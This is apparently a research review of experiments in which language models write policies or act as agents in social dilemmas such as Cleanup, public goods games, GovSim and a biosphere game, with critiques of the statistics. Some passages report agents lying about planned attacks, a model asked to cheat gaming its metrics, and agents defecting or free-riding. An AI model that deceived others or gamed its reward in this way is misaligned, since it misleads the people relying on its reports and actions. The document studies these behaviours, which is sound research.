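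The ranges with and without the metrics overlap in every comparison. For Gemini in Cleanup, results range from 1.44 to 3.49 with the metrics and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. The five seeds provide limited evidence because they show how much one program's results vary by chance, not how much results would vary between programs. Even if the metrics had no effect, all three runs with them would beat all three runs without them one time in twenty.

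A partial rerun gives some idea of how unstable the numbers are. Gallego repeated the Cleanup condition with metrics as a starting point for his follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026). Efficiency fell from 2.75 to 1.93 with Gemini and from 1.37 to 0.86 with Claude, and equality fell to 0.17 and −0.02, respectively. Some decline is unsurprising, because the new runs gave the models a smaller reasoning budget and scored the programs on seeds that weren't used in the revisions. But the 0.82 drop in efficiency for Gemini is almost as large as the gain that Gallego had attributed to the metrics. He didn't rerun the reward-only condition, so it is unknown whether the advantage survived under the new settings.

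Later in the same project, the worst-off agent scored 295 points on one set of five seeds and 100 on another under the same setup. The project then switched to twelve seeds to get steadier results.

The results table in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* omits peace, the only metric directly about fighting. The metric would have been most useful in Gathering, where agents lose time by shooting each other and where the programs differed in how much they fought.

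### What the programs did

Gallego reproduces a program for Gathering from the condition with metrics. The program divides the map into territories, giving each square to the agent that can reach it in the fewest steps, allowing for walls (a Voronoi partition). The borders shift as the agents move. An agent picks the apples in its own territory, waits near spots where apples will soon return, and never fires its beam.

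A program from the reward-only condition instead gives each agent a vertical strip of the map and includes several tiers of rules for when to chase and shoot rivals. Since every rival runs the same program, the agents spend part of the game knocking out copies of themselves, which lowers the average that the model is optimizing. Without the metrics, Gemini's programs reached an equality of 0.97 and an efficiency of 4.58, which suggests that they lost little to fighting, so this problem probably affected Claude more.

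For Cleanup, Gallego contrasts a cleaning schedule that adapts to pollution with fixed roles. He writes that the reward-only programs have allocations that can't correct themselves. The two programs he prints are more alike than that. The one from the condition with metrics sets the number of cleaners by the share of the river that is polluted. The reward-only one names four agents and gives each its own pollution level at which to start cleaning. Assuming that both measure pollution the same way, they send these numbers of agents to the river:

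| Share of river polluted | Program written with metrics | Program written with reward only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 7 | 4 |

Both programs adapt, and at 50% the supposedly fixed one sends more cleaners. Their numbers differ most when the river is very dirty, because the reward-only program can never send more than four. That limit could determine whether the group saves a river that is almost beyond recovery.

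The programs also differ in how well each cleaner works. The program written with the metrics searches for the position and direction from which one shot removes the most waste, while cleaners in the program written without them fire from wherever they stand. Better aim would raise reward under any kind of feedback, and equality and sustainability scores give no hint that aim should be improved. Gallego chose these programs as representative of their conditions, but two examples can't establish that the metrics caused either difference.

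### Feedback aliasing

Gallego attributes the contrast between the games to feedback aliasing. In Cleanup, the group's total reward first rises and then falls as more agents clean. Apples stop growing when there are too few cleaners. When there are too many, the group loses reward to unnecessary cleaning and has too few agents picking apples. Both mistakes can lead to the same average reward, so the average alone may not show whether the group needs more cleaners or fewer.

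Suppose that a full-time cleaner fires 100 times in an episode, loses 1 point per shot, and finishes with −100 points. Each of the other agents can pick as many as 350 apples if enough grow. A single cleaner can't keep up with the waste, so the nine pickers get 100 apples each by about step 400, and then no more apples grow. With three or more cleaners, apples never run short. Sustainability here is the average time at which apples are picked, taken over the agents that picked any.

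| Full-time cleaners | Apples picked | Mean reward | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 80 | 0.78 | 200 |
| 3 | 2,450 | 215 | 0.56 | 500 |
| 6 | 1,400 | 80 | −0.35 | 500 |

In Gallego's account, the metrics help because low sustainability indicates too little cleaning and low equality indicates too much. A mean reward of 80 doesn't by itself show whether to add cleaners or remove them. A sustainability of 200 would suggest that the apples ran out early, and an equality of −0.35 would suggest that many agents are cleaning the river while a few collect the apples.

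The account works in this example because the same agents clean throughout. Equality depends on how the group divides the cleaning as well as on how many agents clean at a time. If all ten agents took turns in the six cleaning jobs, each would finish with 80 points and equality would be 1, although the group would still overclean by the same amount. Equality would also be 1 if all ten took turns at a single cleaning job.

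Programs in Gallego's follow-up show that equality can vary widely with how agents divide the cleaning, even when efficiency is similar. One program with permanent cleaners reached an efficiency of 3.25 and an equality of 0.61. Another kept three agents cleaning at a time and rotated them every 50 steps, reaching an efficiency of 3.19 and an equality of 0.98. Judging by equality alone, a model might think that the first group had far too many cleaners, even though both groups were about equally efficient.

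In the most extreme cases of over-cleaning, equality reaches its maximum. Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, wrote a first program for Cleanup whose agents kept firing the cleaning beam and never collected apples. Each of the ten agents lost 1,000 points, and equality was 1.00, as in the earlier group where everyone cleaned and nobody ate. Reward alone is enough to diagnose such cases, because agents can lose points only if they clean or fight.

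Sustainability is more informative when a policy performs very badly. Gallego's simplest comparison program always walks to the nearest apple and never cleans. Its sustainability in Cleanup was 16.4, compared with 433 for Gemini when it was shown the metrics, so the apples ran out almost at once. Yet its equality was 0.61, higher than any of the language models' averages in that game.

The two mistakes are harder to tell apart in less extreme cases. One cleaner might keep the river half clean for the whole episode, so that apples grow slowly but steadily and sustainability stays near 500. Sustainability also depends on what the software enters for a full-time cleaner, who has no picking time to average. If it enters zero, sustainability in the example becomes 180 with one cleaner and 200 with six, and no longer separates the two mistakes.

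The model could also look for what went wrong by reading its own code, which showed how many agents it had assigned to the river. Gallego describes each revision as starting from only the latest program and its results. A list of earlier programs and their rewards, or a simple count of the waste left in the river, might have resolved the ambiguity just as well. With the list, a model that saw the reward rise when it went from one cleaner to two would have good reason to try three. In the follow-up, a second AI agent was free to redesign the whole setup, and it added functions for counting waste in all eight Cleanup runs.

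Aliasing may still explain the difference between the games. In Gathering, according to Gallego, the agents mainly need to stop getting in each other's way, so the reward already indicates what to change. But an earlier version of the paper, *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, explained similar results without aliasing. It suggested that sustainability scores led the model to assign enough cleaners, that equality scores led it to balance the roles, and that peace and equality scores steered it away from fighting. Both explanations came after the results, and with only two games, many differences between them would fit those results. For example, Gemini's programs for Gathering may have had little room left to improve.

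### What the comparison leaves out

The models had more information in one condition than in the other, and more information often helps whether or not it concerns the group. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method in which a program improves a design using written comments instead of a single score. In one example, the design is a drug molecule, and the comment is that one candidate binds better because it forms a particular chemical bond. The extra detail is useful even though no social dilemma is involved.

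To show that social metrics help agents coordinate, an experiment would have to compare them with other feedback of similar length. Gallego showed either all four metrics or none, so we can't tell from his results which of them helped. He suggests that future work test only some of the metrics, such as efficiency without equality.

Gallego kept facts about the games out of the metrics' definitions, but words like "fairness" and "sustainability" might still prompt a model to think about sharing work and protecting the apples, whatever the numbers are. This could be tested by showing the definitions without values, or with values from a different program. If programs improved just as much with the wrong numbers, the improvement would be due to the wording.

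The hint may be weak because the models in both conditions had already been told what sort of problem they faced. The game description for Cleanup addresses the model as an expert in game theory designing policies for a "multi-agent Sequential Social Dilemma". A model trained on the literature about Cleanup doesn't need a definition of equality to infer that some agents must clean. The models were also asked to explain their reasoning before writing any code, and those explanations could help identify revisions that respond to a particular metric.

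### Whether the models pursued fairness

On average, efficiency and equality rose together in Cleanup, and Gallego takes this as evidence that the metrics didn't cause over-optimisation. If the models had treated equality as a target, they would have raised it even where doing so reduced reward.

Part of the increase in equality comes from the formula, which divides the gaps between agents by the group's total, so a richer group scores higher even when the gaps stay the same size. If Gemini's agents had kept the same gaps in points while efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75, equality would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.43. It actually rose to 0.54, so higher efficiency alone could explain roughly three quarters of the increase. For Claude, it could explain a little under half. These are rough estimates because the published figures are averages over several episodes.

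The code supports the same conclusion. In the adaptive cleaning program, the agents with the lowest numbers always clean first, so agent 0 goes to the river whenever cleaning is needed and agents 7, 8 and 9 never go. Rotating these jobs would have been an obvious way to raise the equality score. This program therefore does not support Gallego's earlier suggestion that equality scores encouraged balanced roles.

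His follow-up more clearly separates reporting a metric from rewarding it. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly changed the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the program-writing model, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. That score was efficiency in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others. In both cases, the coding agent could also see the equality of earlier attempts.

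| Cleanup, average of two runs | Score to maximise | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Worst-off agent's return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude | Worst-off agent's return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

None of the four runs scored on efficiency produced a way to share the cleaning fairly, but all four runs scored on the worst-off agent did. In three of those, the agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and picking together. With Gemini, the fairer programs were only about 1% less efficient, yet the coding agent wrote them only when it was scored on the worst-off agent.

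The instructions at the start of each run described the worst-off agent's return as a measure of justice, so the idea of fairness was always available, but the runs differed in whether it counted. These results suggest that the models in the first experiment would also have pursued equality only when it helped them raise reward. That supports Gallego's claim that the metrics did not lead the models to pursue fairness excessively, and makes equality a less likely source of the gains in Cleanup.

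Targeting fairness did not always reduce efficiency. In single runs with the smaller Gemma model, programs reached an efficiency of 1.71 when the score was the worst-off agent's return and 0.87 when the score was efficiency itself. Gallego suggests that the need to share work forced the weaker model to adopt a more organised plan.

The two experiments provide little evidence about what happens under stronger pressure to raise the metrics. Three revisions give a model little opportunity to search for unusual ways to raise a metric, and the instructions asked it throughout to seek reward. In a separate test, Gallego found that a model asked to cheat could raise its reward and the metrics together, although he saw no evidence of cheating in the ordinary runs.

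Adding more revisions would not isolate the effect of pressure either. In the follow-up, four or five consecutive revisions tended to spoil programs that already worked. Of 46 changes that the coding agent tried and discarded, Gallego attributes 11 to excessive revision, 8 to too many hints and 4 to overly detailed feedback. If metrics hurt performance in a longer experiment, the cause might be confusion rather than an attempt to raise the metrics.

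### Feedback to a designer and feedback to a player

In this experiment, one program controlled all ten agents, and the goal was to maximize their average reward, which is a tenth of the group's total. The models therefore never had to choose between an agent's interest and the group's. No agent could exploit another whose program was more generous, because they all ran the same one.

In the invented example above, moving from one cleaner to three raises the mean reward from 80 to 215. Someone writing the program for everyone would consider this an improvement. But the two agents who switch from picking to cleaning each go from 100 points to −100, so they would stay in the orchard if they chose for themselves. An accurate report that sustainability was 200 would not change their choice, because it changes neither the points lost by cleaning nor who gets the apples.

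Taking turns makes the plan fairer without removing this temptation. If three agents clean at any time and all ten rotate, everyone finishes with 215. An agent that skipped its turns would finish with more, as long as the other nine took theirs. A shared program prevents this, since its author can't let one agent skip a turn without writing the exception into everyone's code.

Gallego makes this point himself, but readers can easily miss it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a study of simulated marketplaces, cites his experiment as evidence that "providing agents with four social-metric signals" produces significantly more cooperative behaviour. The metrics went to the model that wrote the agents' program, not to the agents in the games. The experiment also had three runs in each condition, too few to support the word "significantly".

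Language models behave very differently when they play for themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in four social dilemmas, recent models consistently defected when nothing in the game supported cooperation, and in most cases they defected every time. The games are much simpler than Cleanup and the benchmark doesn't test the four metrics, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, they show why a model's success at organising ten agents is poor evidence of how it would act as one of them.

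In a closer test of the original question, ten models would each write code for one agent, with that agent's reward as the only goal. All ten would receive the same four metrics after each round. The models might all infer from a low sustainability score that the river needs cleaning, but each model's agent would still earn more if another agent did the work. Gallego lists different code for different agents as a next step in his research.

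## Language-model agents shown what others contributed

A shared program removes the temptation to free-ride, but it returns when each agent chooses for itself. In several recent experiments, each language model decides its own contribution and earns its own payoff. These experiments don't use the four social metrics, but they vary what agents learn about one another's contributions, either as a group figure or as individual records.

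In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran 1,080 games of 20 rounds with ten agents each. All the agents were copies of qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and they couldn't send messages. The researchers varied the number of observation links, each of which let one agent see what another had done in earlier rounds, but not what it had earned. After the first round, the main experiment added 0, 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 or 90 randomly chosen links out of a possible 90.

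### The group total was always on display

In Ilami and Heydari's public goods game, every agent learned the pool's total after each round and how far it fell short of the maximum, however many links the agent had. This included agents in the condition without links, which Ilami and Heydari describe as "no information". The total is a social metric in the strict sense, so the experiment tests how adding individual records affects agents who already have a group metric. It can't show whether the group metric helps or harms, because every condition included it.

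An agent that can see all nine others learns nothing new about the size of the pool, only who gave how much of it.

### More links, lower contributions

In the public goods game, each agent has 20 tokens a round. Each token it contributes returns 0.5 to the agent and 5 to the whole group, including the agent. Each agent earns 100 a round if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among nine full contributors earns 110.

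Welfare here is the sum of all payoffs over the 20 rounds, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. It was 9,299 with no links, 8,735 with 25, 6,204 with 70 and 5,514 with all 90. These payoffs imply that average contributions fell from about 13 tokens to just under 6. If every game with all the links is paired with every game with none, the game with all the links had lower welfare in over nine out of ten pairs.

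The other five games reward different things:

- **Bandit:** agents can pay to try an unknown option whose value is the same for everyone.
- **Sum guessing:** the agents' guesses have to add up to a hidden number.
- **Stag hunt:** a hunt pays off only if all ten agents join it.
- **Threshold game:** contributions pay nothing until they reach a total of 800 tokens.
- **El Farol:** a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than seven agents go.

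The table's last column shows the rank correlation between welfare and the number of links, from −1 (welfare always falls as links increase) to 1 (welfare always rises).

| Game | Welfare, no links | Welfare, all 90 links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1,823 | 2,031 | 0.89 |
| Sum guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | 0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
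| Threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

Ilami and Heydari conclude that individual records help, or at least do no harm, when the action that tempts each agent also benefits the group, and that they lower welfare when it doesn't. With twelve runs at each number of links, the trend is statistically significant in every game except the stag hunt, so those trends are fairly reliable for this model and these payoffs.

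The general rule has much weaker support. Its test compares three games with three others and gives a p-value of 0.05. Six games can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, so 0.05 is the lowest value the test can produce, even when the two sets separate perfectly. The result also depends on which set includes the threshold game. Ilami and Heydari call it a hybrid in which links could help or harm, but count it among the games where they expect harm.

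El Farol is the only congestion game, and its agents coordinated badly even without links. They earned 192, whereas a group that sent six agents to the bar every round would have earned about 820. The researchers adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could change the outcome, so the sizes of these effects don't reliably predict those in other games.

### The path of the threshold game

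Welfare in the threshold game fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that free-riding spreads first, that the links then help agents reach the threshold together, and that free-riding dominates again at full disclosure.

The recovery may be partly due to chance. Results varied much more between runs in the middle of the range, where the standard error roughly quadrupled. In additional runs, the researchers kept total observation at the 70-link level but concentrated it early or late in the game, and welfare was only 2,728 and 2,935. Either agents need a steady view of one another to reach the threshold, or the welfare of 3,572 was unusually high by chance.

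The low welfare values could mean that agents contributed too little, but they could also mean that agents kept contributing for too long. Once contributions reach 800 tokens, the project pays the group 400 tokens in every remaining round, and any further contribution is wasted. A group that never contributed would score about 2,570. A group that contributed everything in all 20 rounds would score about 3,650, assuming that payments start in the round after the threshold is met. A group that stopped at the threshold would score about 5,500.

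### Imitation and the average

Ilami and Heydari explain the results by imitation. In their model, an agent's next action is a weighted average of its own last action, the actions it observed, and a target towards which the group feedback pulls it:

$$a_i^{t+1} = \eta\,\theta^* + (1-\eta-\kappa)\,a_i^t + \kappa\,\bar{a}_i^{\,t}$$

Here $a_i^t$ is what agent $i$ did in round $t$, $\bar{a}_i^{\,t}$ is the average action of the agents it can see, and $\theta^*$ is the target. The weight $\kappa$ is the strength of imitation, and $\eta$ is the strength of the feedback. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0$, an agent that gave 12 tokens and saw others give 4 on average gives 8 in the next round.

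The agents' logged choices support the idea that they imitate. In the public goods game, when the agents it could see had given one more token on average, an agent gave about 0.38 tokens more in the next round. Contributions by agents it couldn't see made almost no difference. In El Farol, agents moved away from what they saw others do, as expected in a game that rewards being different.

But imitation of this kind doesn't explain why contributions fall. When everyone can see everyone, high contributors move down towards the average and low contributors move up by the same total amount. Averaging the equation over all ten agents gives

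$$\bar{a}^{\,t+1} = \eta\,\theta^* + (1-\eta)\,\bar{a}^{\,t}$$

and $\kappa$ has dropped out. The average would follow the same path with all 90 links as with none. Welfare in the public goods game depends only on total contributions, so it wouldn't change either.

Agents must respond unevenly to what others give, perhaps lowering their own contributions a lot after seeing someone give less but raising them only a little after seeing someone give more. Showing individual records would then lower contributions because it reveals the lowest contributors, whom a group total hides. Ilami and Heydari call their equation a caricature and use the experiment to test whether links spread generosity or free-riding.

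### Who sees whom

The arrangement of the links also mattered in the three games where links did harm. Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each. Welfare was lowest in a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, and highest in a network with a few highly connected hubs. In the public goods game, welfare was 6,189 in the barbell and 8,870 in the hub network, close to the 9,299 that groups reached without links. Across the three games, welfare in the barbell was 13% to 33% lower than in the best network.

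The barbell network clearly did worst only in the public goods game. In the threshold game it scored 3,110, just below the 3,135 scored by a network with evenly spread links, and the random networks with 40 links did worse than both.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster in a barbell network settles into its own bad habits because too little information about the whole group crosses the narrow bridge. This fits poorly with their design, since every agent received the group total in every network. If the clusters did get stuck, they did so despite seeing an accurate group metric.

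### Seeing others and being seen

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a very similar comparison in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* and found the opposite result. They ran a ten-round public goods game with groups of ten agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Agents in the anonymous condition saw only the group's average contribution, while those in the public condition saw each agent's contribution. Some groups also included one or two bots that always gave everything.

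In the no-bot baseline of the researchers' statistical model, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Showing individual contributions cancelled the decline. The evidence is weaker than Ilami and Heydari's because each condition had only three runs. The researchers also set the language models to give their most predictable answers, so the runs may have been nearly identical.

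Several differences between the two games could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues used larger models, set a lower private return of 0.3 per token, and let agents carry their wealth from round to round. In their public condition, agents could also easily work out that everyone could see them. Ilami and Heydari's agents learned whom they could watch, but not who was watching them.

Some of GPT-4.1's behaviour suggests that it responded to being observed. It tended to give less than it predicted the others would, but gave more than it predicted when contributions were public and two of the ten agents were generous bots. Hu and colleagues interpret this as adapting to scrutiny. If they are right, a public record can raise contributions because agents act to improve how they appear on it, which is closer to treating the reported number as a target than to using it to coordinate.

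### A group rate against personal records

An earlier experiment compared a group figure with individual records more directly. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) placed 20 agents based on Llama 3 70B in a random network, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours for 20 steps. Agents always saw the last moves in each pairing. Some also saw their own long-run cooperation rate, along with either their neighbours' average rate or each partner's individual rate.

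In another condition, a manager program chose what each agent saw at each step. It learned by trial and error, with the agents' total payoff as its reward, but it couldn't change their payoffs or give them orders.

| What agents saw | Cooperation, average | Cooperation, last step |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the manager chose | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and neighbours' average rate | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
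| Last moves and each partner's own rate | 11% | 4% |

The neighbours' average is the closest thing in these experiments to a reported social metric, and adding it raised cooperation by 14 percentage points. Adding personal records almost eliminated cooperation. According to Chen and colleagues, the records made agents unforgiving. Agents chose more or less at random at the start, so many acquired a poor record early, and their partners then defected against them. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, individual records are valuable because they let players punish the right person.

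Showing agents a group's cooperation rate can also reduce cooperation. In tests of single decisions, agents whose last round had ended in mutual cooperation always cooperated again if they saw only that round's moves, but never did if they also read that they and their neighbours "rarely" cooperated. After mutual defection, agents cooperated 49% of the time when they saw no rates, never when both rates were "rarely", and every time when both were "often".

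Chen and colleagues first gave the agents the rates as percentages, but the agents reacted abruptly around thresholds such as 70%. The researchers then switched to words and refined the prompts until behaviour shifted sensibly with the information. They needed responsive agents to test the manager, but because they chose prompts that produced responsiveness, the result isn't evidence that language models generally respond this way. Each row of the table also comes from only ten runs.

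### Whether agents adjust at all

A reported number cannot change how agents behave if they follow a fixed habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, looked for such habits in 3,950 games with five commercial models. In their collective-risk dilemma, each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best on average by contributing nothing if that probability is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120, for example 20 each, if it is above one half.

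Four of the five models paid about 20 units per player at every positive risk level. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could help nobody. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly tell whether paying was worthwhile at a given risk, but their payments hardly changed with the risk. A sentence in the instructions saying that only the agent's own final cash mattered had a much larger effect. It cut Claude's payments at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4.

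The models did respond to other players. In games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much four of the models paid, while risk explained at most 5%. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost stopped paying once they could see from the record that the outcome was settled. However, when their partners never paid, Qwen3-235B paid another 12.1 units and Grok 4.20 another 11.1 after the target was out of reach.

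These agents saw every player's contributions but not the group metric, the running total of the pool. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the waste. Showing agents the total would be a simple way to test this.

Showing a total might help less with Qwen3-235B's other failure. Groups of this model usually contributed 2 units each for nine rounds, which would bring the pool to 108, and then contributed almost nothing in the last round. They reached the target in 2% of games. The model skipped its last contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number rather than the amount in the pool.

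In other experiments, responses to the same display varied widely between models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents playing a public goods game saw anonymised records of everyone's contributions and payoffs. They could also join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Contributions rose and stayed high with Llama 3.3 70B and collapsed with o1-mini. With o3-mini on its low and medium reasoning settings, they stayed near 10 of 20 tokens whatever the others did. These are older models, but later tests also found departures from the human pattern, in which contributions usually decline. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), eight of eleven open-weight models contributed close to the human level in the first round, but none matched people's contributions at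 the end of the game.

Bin Tareaf also tested how small changes to a prompt affect behaviour. Presenting the same information differently, for instance by adding summary statistics that agents could work out from the history, changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons across several games. Changing what the agents were given, such as their persona or the length of their memory, did so in 56 of 111. This fits with agents using reported numbers for their information, although the count of 8 covers several kinds of change besides added statistics. Some changes in presentation did have large effects. Listing two actions in the opposite order, for example, changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Because behaviour can differ this much between models and prompts, Ilami and Heydari's results for one small model may not apply to others.

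### Strategies that read a group count

In larger groups, individual records become unwieldy, and agents may be able to use only a group figure. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256. They asked three language models to write strategies, which then played without further help from the models. Each strategy received the number of players who had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group.

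How the strategies used the count of cooperators depended on the game's payoffs. In the public goods game, many of the group-minded strategies were conditionally cooperative, contributing when enough others had. On average, those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closest to cooperating if at least one of the three other players had, while those by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were closest to cooperating only if all three had. In a threshold game, more strategies defected when enough others were cooperating, which saves the group unnecessary contributions.

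The count did little to restrain the selfish strategies, which cooperated in only 8% to 14% of cases in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. In groups of four, welfare in the public goods game settled at 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare settled at 4%. Part of that gap arises because a contribution returns half its value to the giver in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

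In a third game, players drew on a shared stock that could run out. The strategies depended mainly on how much was left, and less on how many others had held back.

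## Language-model agents told how much of a shared resource remains

Agents that know how much of a resource remains can judge how close they are to losing it, but not how much they can safely take. In the experiments described here, giving agents the remaining stock alone did little to save the resource. Telling them how much each could take without shrinking the stock often helped much more. Both numbers differ from the sustainability metric of Perolat and colleagues, which measures when agents collected their rewards rather than the resource itself.

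### A count of the biosphere

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of telling agents how much of a shared resource remains. Twenty agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini built up industries and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared biosphere. Each agent had about five neighbours and began with 5 black blocks (polluting industry), 10 green blocks (clean industry) and 5 red blocks (military power).

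Every turn, the biosphere lost one block for each black block in the game, and one for each red block that an agent held beyond its number of green ones. An agent could attack one neighbour a turn, and if it had more red blocks than its target, it stole some of the target's industry. An agent with no industry left was eliminated. Everyone lost if the biosphere ran out. Agents could win together by lasting until the final turn, or one agent could win alone by eliminating the rest.

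The researchers also falsely told the agents that clean energy could rebuild the biosphere, when it could only slow the losses. The study was mainly about deception, and every condition included this false claim.

For the disclosure test, Bhandary and colleagues added a line to the prompt that gave the number of biosphere blocks left, updated every turn. They ran the game five times with this line and five times without it at each of two starting levels, 2,000 and 10,000 blocks. With or without the line, every run that started with 2,000 blocks ended in extinction, and every run that started with 10,000 ended with several agents alive. The line also hardly changed the share of agents that survived.

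The starting positions explain much of this. Twenty agents with 5 black blocks each use up 100 blocks a turn. At that rate, a biosphere of 2,000 is gone after 20 turns, while one of 10,000 still has 6,000 blocks after 40. Extinction at the lower starting level seems to have been avoidable, because the rules let agents convert black blocks into green ones. But no group that saw the count fall converted enough blocks to save itself.

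The count did affect consumption and fighting along the way. Groups that started with 10,000 blocks kept 73% of them on average without the count and 57% with it. In groups that started with 2,000, the number of attacks fell from 284 to 223 with the count. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that agents consumed less cautiously once they knew the stock was safe, and fought less once they knew it would run out.

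The added line contained only a number, so the agents would have had to work out whether the stock was safe or headed for collapse. The change in attacks could also be due to shorter runs. The researchers compared total attacks, and a run stops when the biosphere is gone, so groups that saw the count would have had less time to fight if they died out sooner.

Bhandary and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that information about the biosphere reduced depletion, or the claim in their introduction that it reduced lying. Depletion rose by about 60% at the higher starting level, and at the lower level every group used up everything. The count may have slowed depletion at the lower level without preventing it, but the published comparison doesn't show this. Agents' announcements about their next attack were false 65% to 70% of the time with or without the count. Only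 the type of lie changed, with agents more often threatening an attack that never came and less often naming one target and striking another.

The higher consumption is evidence against agents treating a reported number as a target, because agents that wanted to keep the displayed count high would have used less of the biosphere. The result fits better with agents using the count to judge how much they could safely take. The extra consumption did not clearly make anyone worse off, since blocks left over at the end earned nothing and the same share of agents survived. The finding may not carry over to other games, because the experiment used one model and five runs per condition, and every prompt included a false claim about regeneration.

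### Fighting in the same game

This game also provides the closest evidence on reported metrics and conflict. The researchers counted attacks as an outcome, but the agents never saw a peace score or any other figure for the group's level of fighting.

Other kinds of information affected attacks more than the biosphere count did. In 96 exploratory runs, attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbours' holdings and so identify weak targets, yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. In later runs, letting agents announce their next attack raised attacks slightly. It cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but also lowered the average agent's chance of survival from 65% to 35%.

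Fighting and conservation therefore increased together, as they did in Perolat and colleagues' orchard once agents learned to use the beam. If the agents in this game had seen a peace score, they could not have inferred from a low value that the biosphere was in danger.

### How much each agent can take

Most research on language models and shared resources builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A game lasts at most twelve months.

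The agents always know how many fish are in the lake, so GovSim doesn't test whether knowing the stock helps. It does show that agents can know the figure and still destroy the resource. In a replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), five copies of GPT-4o mini split the lake equally in the first month, taking 20 tons each and leaving no fish.

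These agents needed the sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that doesn't reduce next month's stock. Because the remaining fish double, the threshold is half the current stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, and a lake with 80 tons can supply 40, or 8 per agent.

In one condition, Piatti and colleagues added this number to each agent's memory in a sentence of the form "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", where F is one agent's share of the threshold. They also ran two versions with the same arithmetic but different stories, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and the other about factory owners polluting a river. The table gives the average number of months the resource lasted in five runs, first without the sentence and then with it.

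| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

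Across all the models tested, the sentence made the resource last four months longer on average, excluding two cases that had already reached twelve months. It also raised each agent's total catch by 29 tons, out of a possible 120.

The sentence doesn't remove the temptation to overfish, because an agent that knows the threshold can still gain by exceeding it if the others then catch less so that the lake recovers. Suppose the lake is full and four agents take 10 tons each, but the fifth takes 20. The 40 tons that remain grow to 80. If everyone then takes 6 tons, the lake is full again a month later. The agent that overfished has caught 26 tons in two months, compared with 20 if it had kept to its share, while each of the others has caught only 16.

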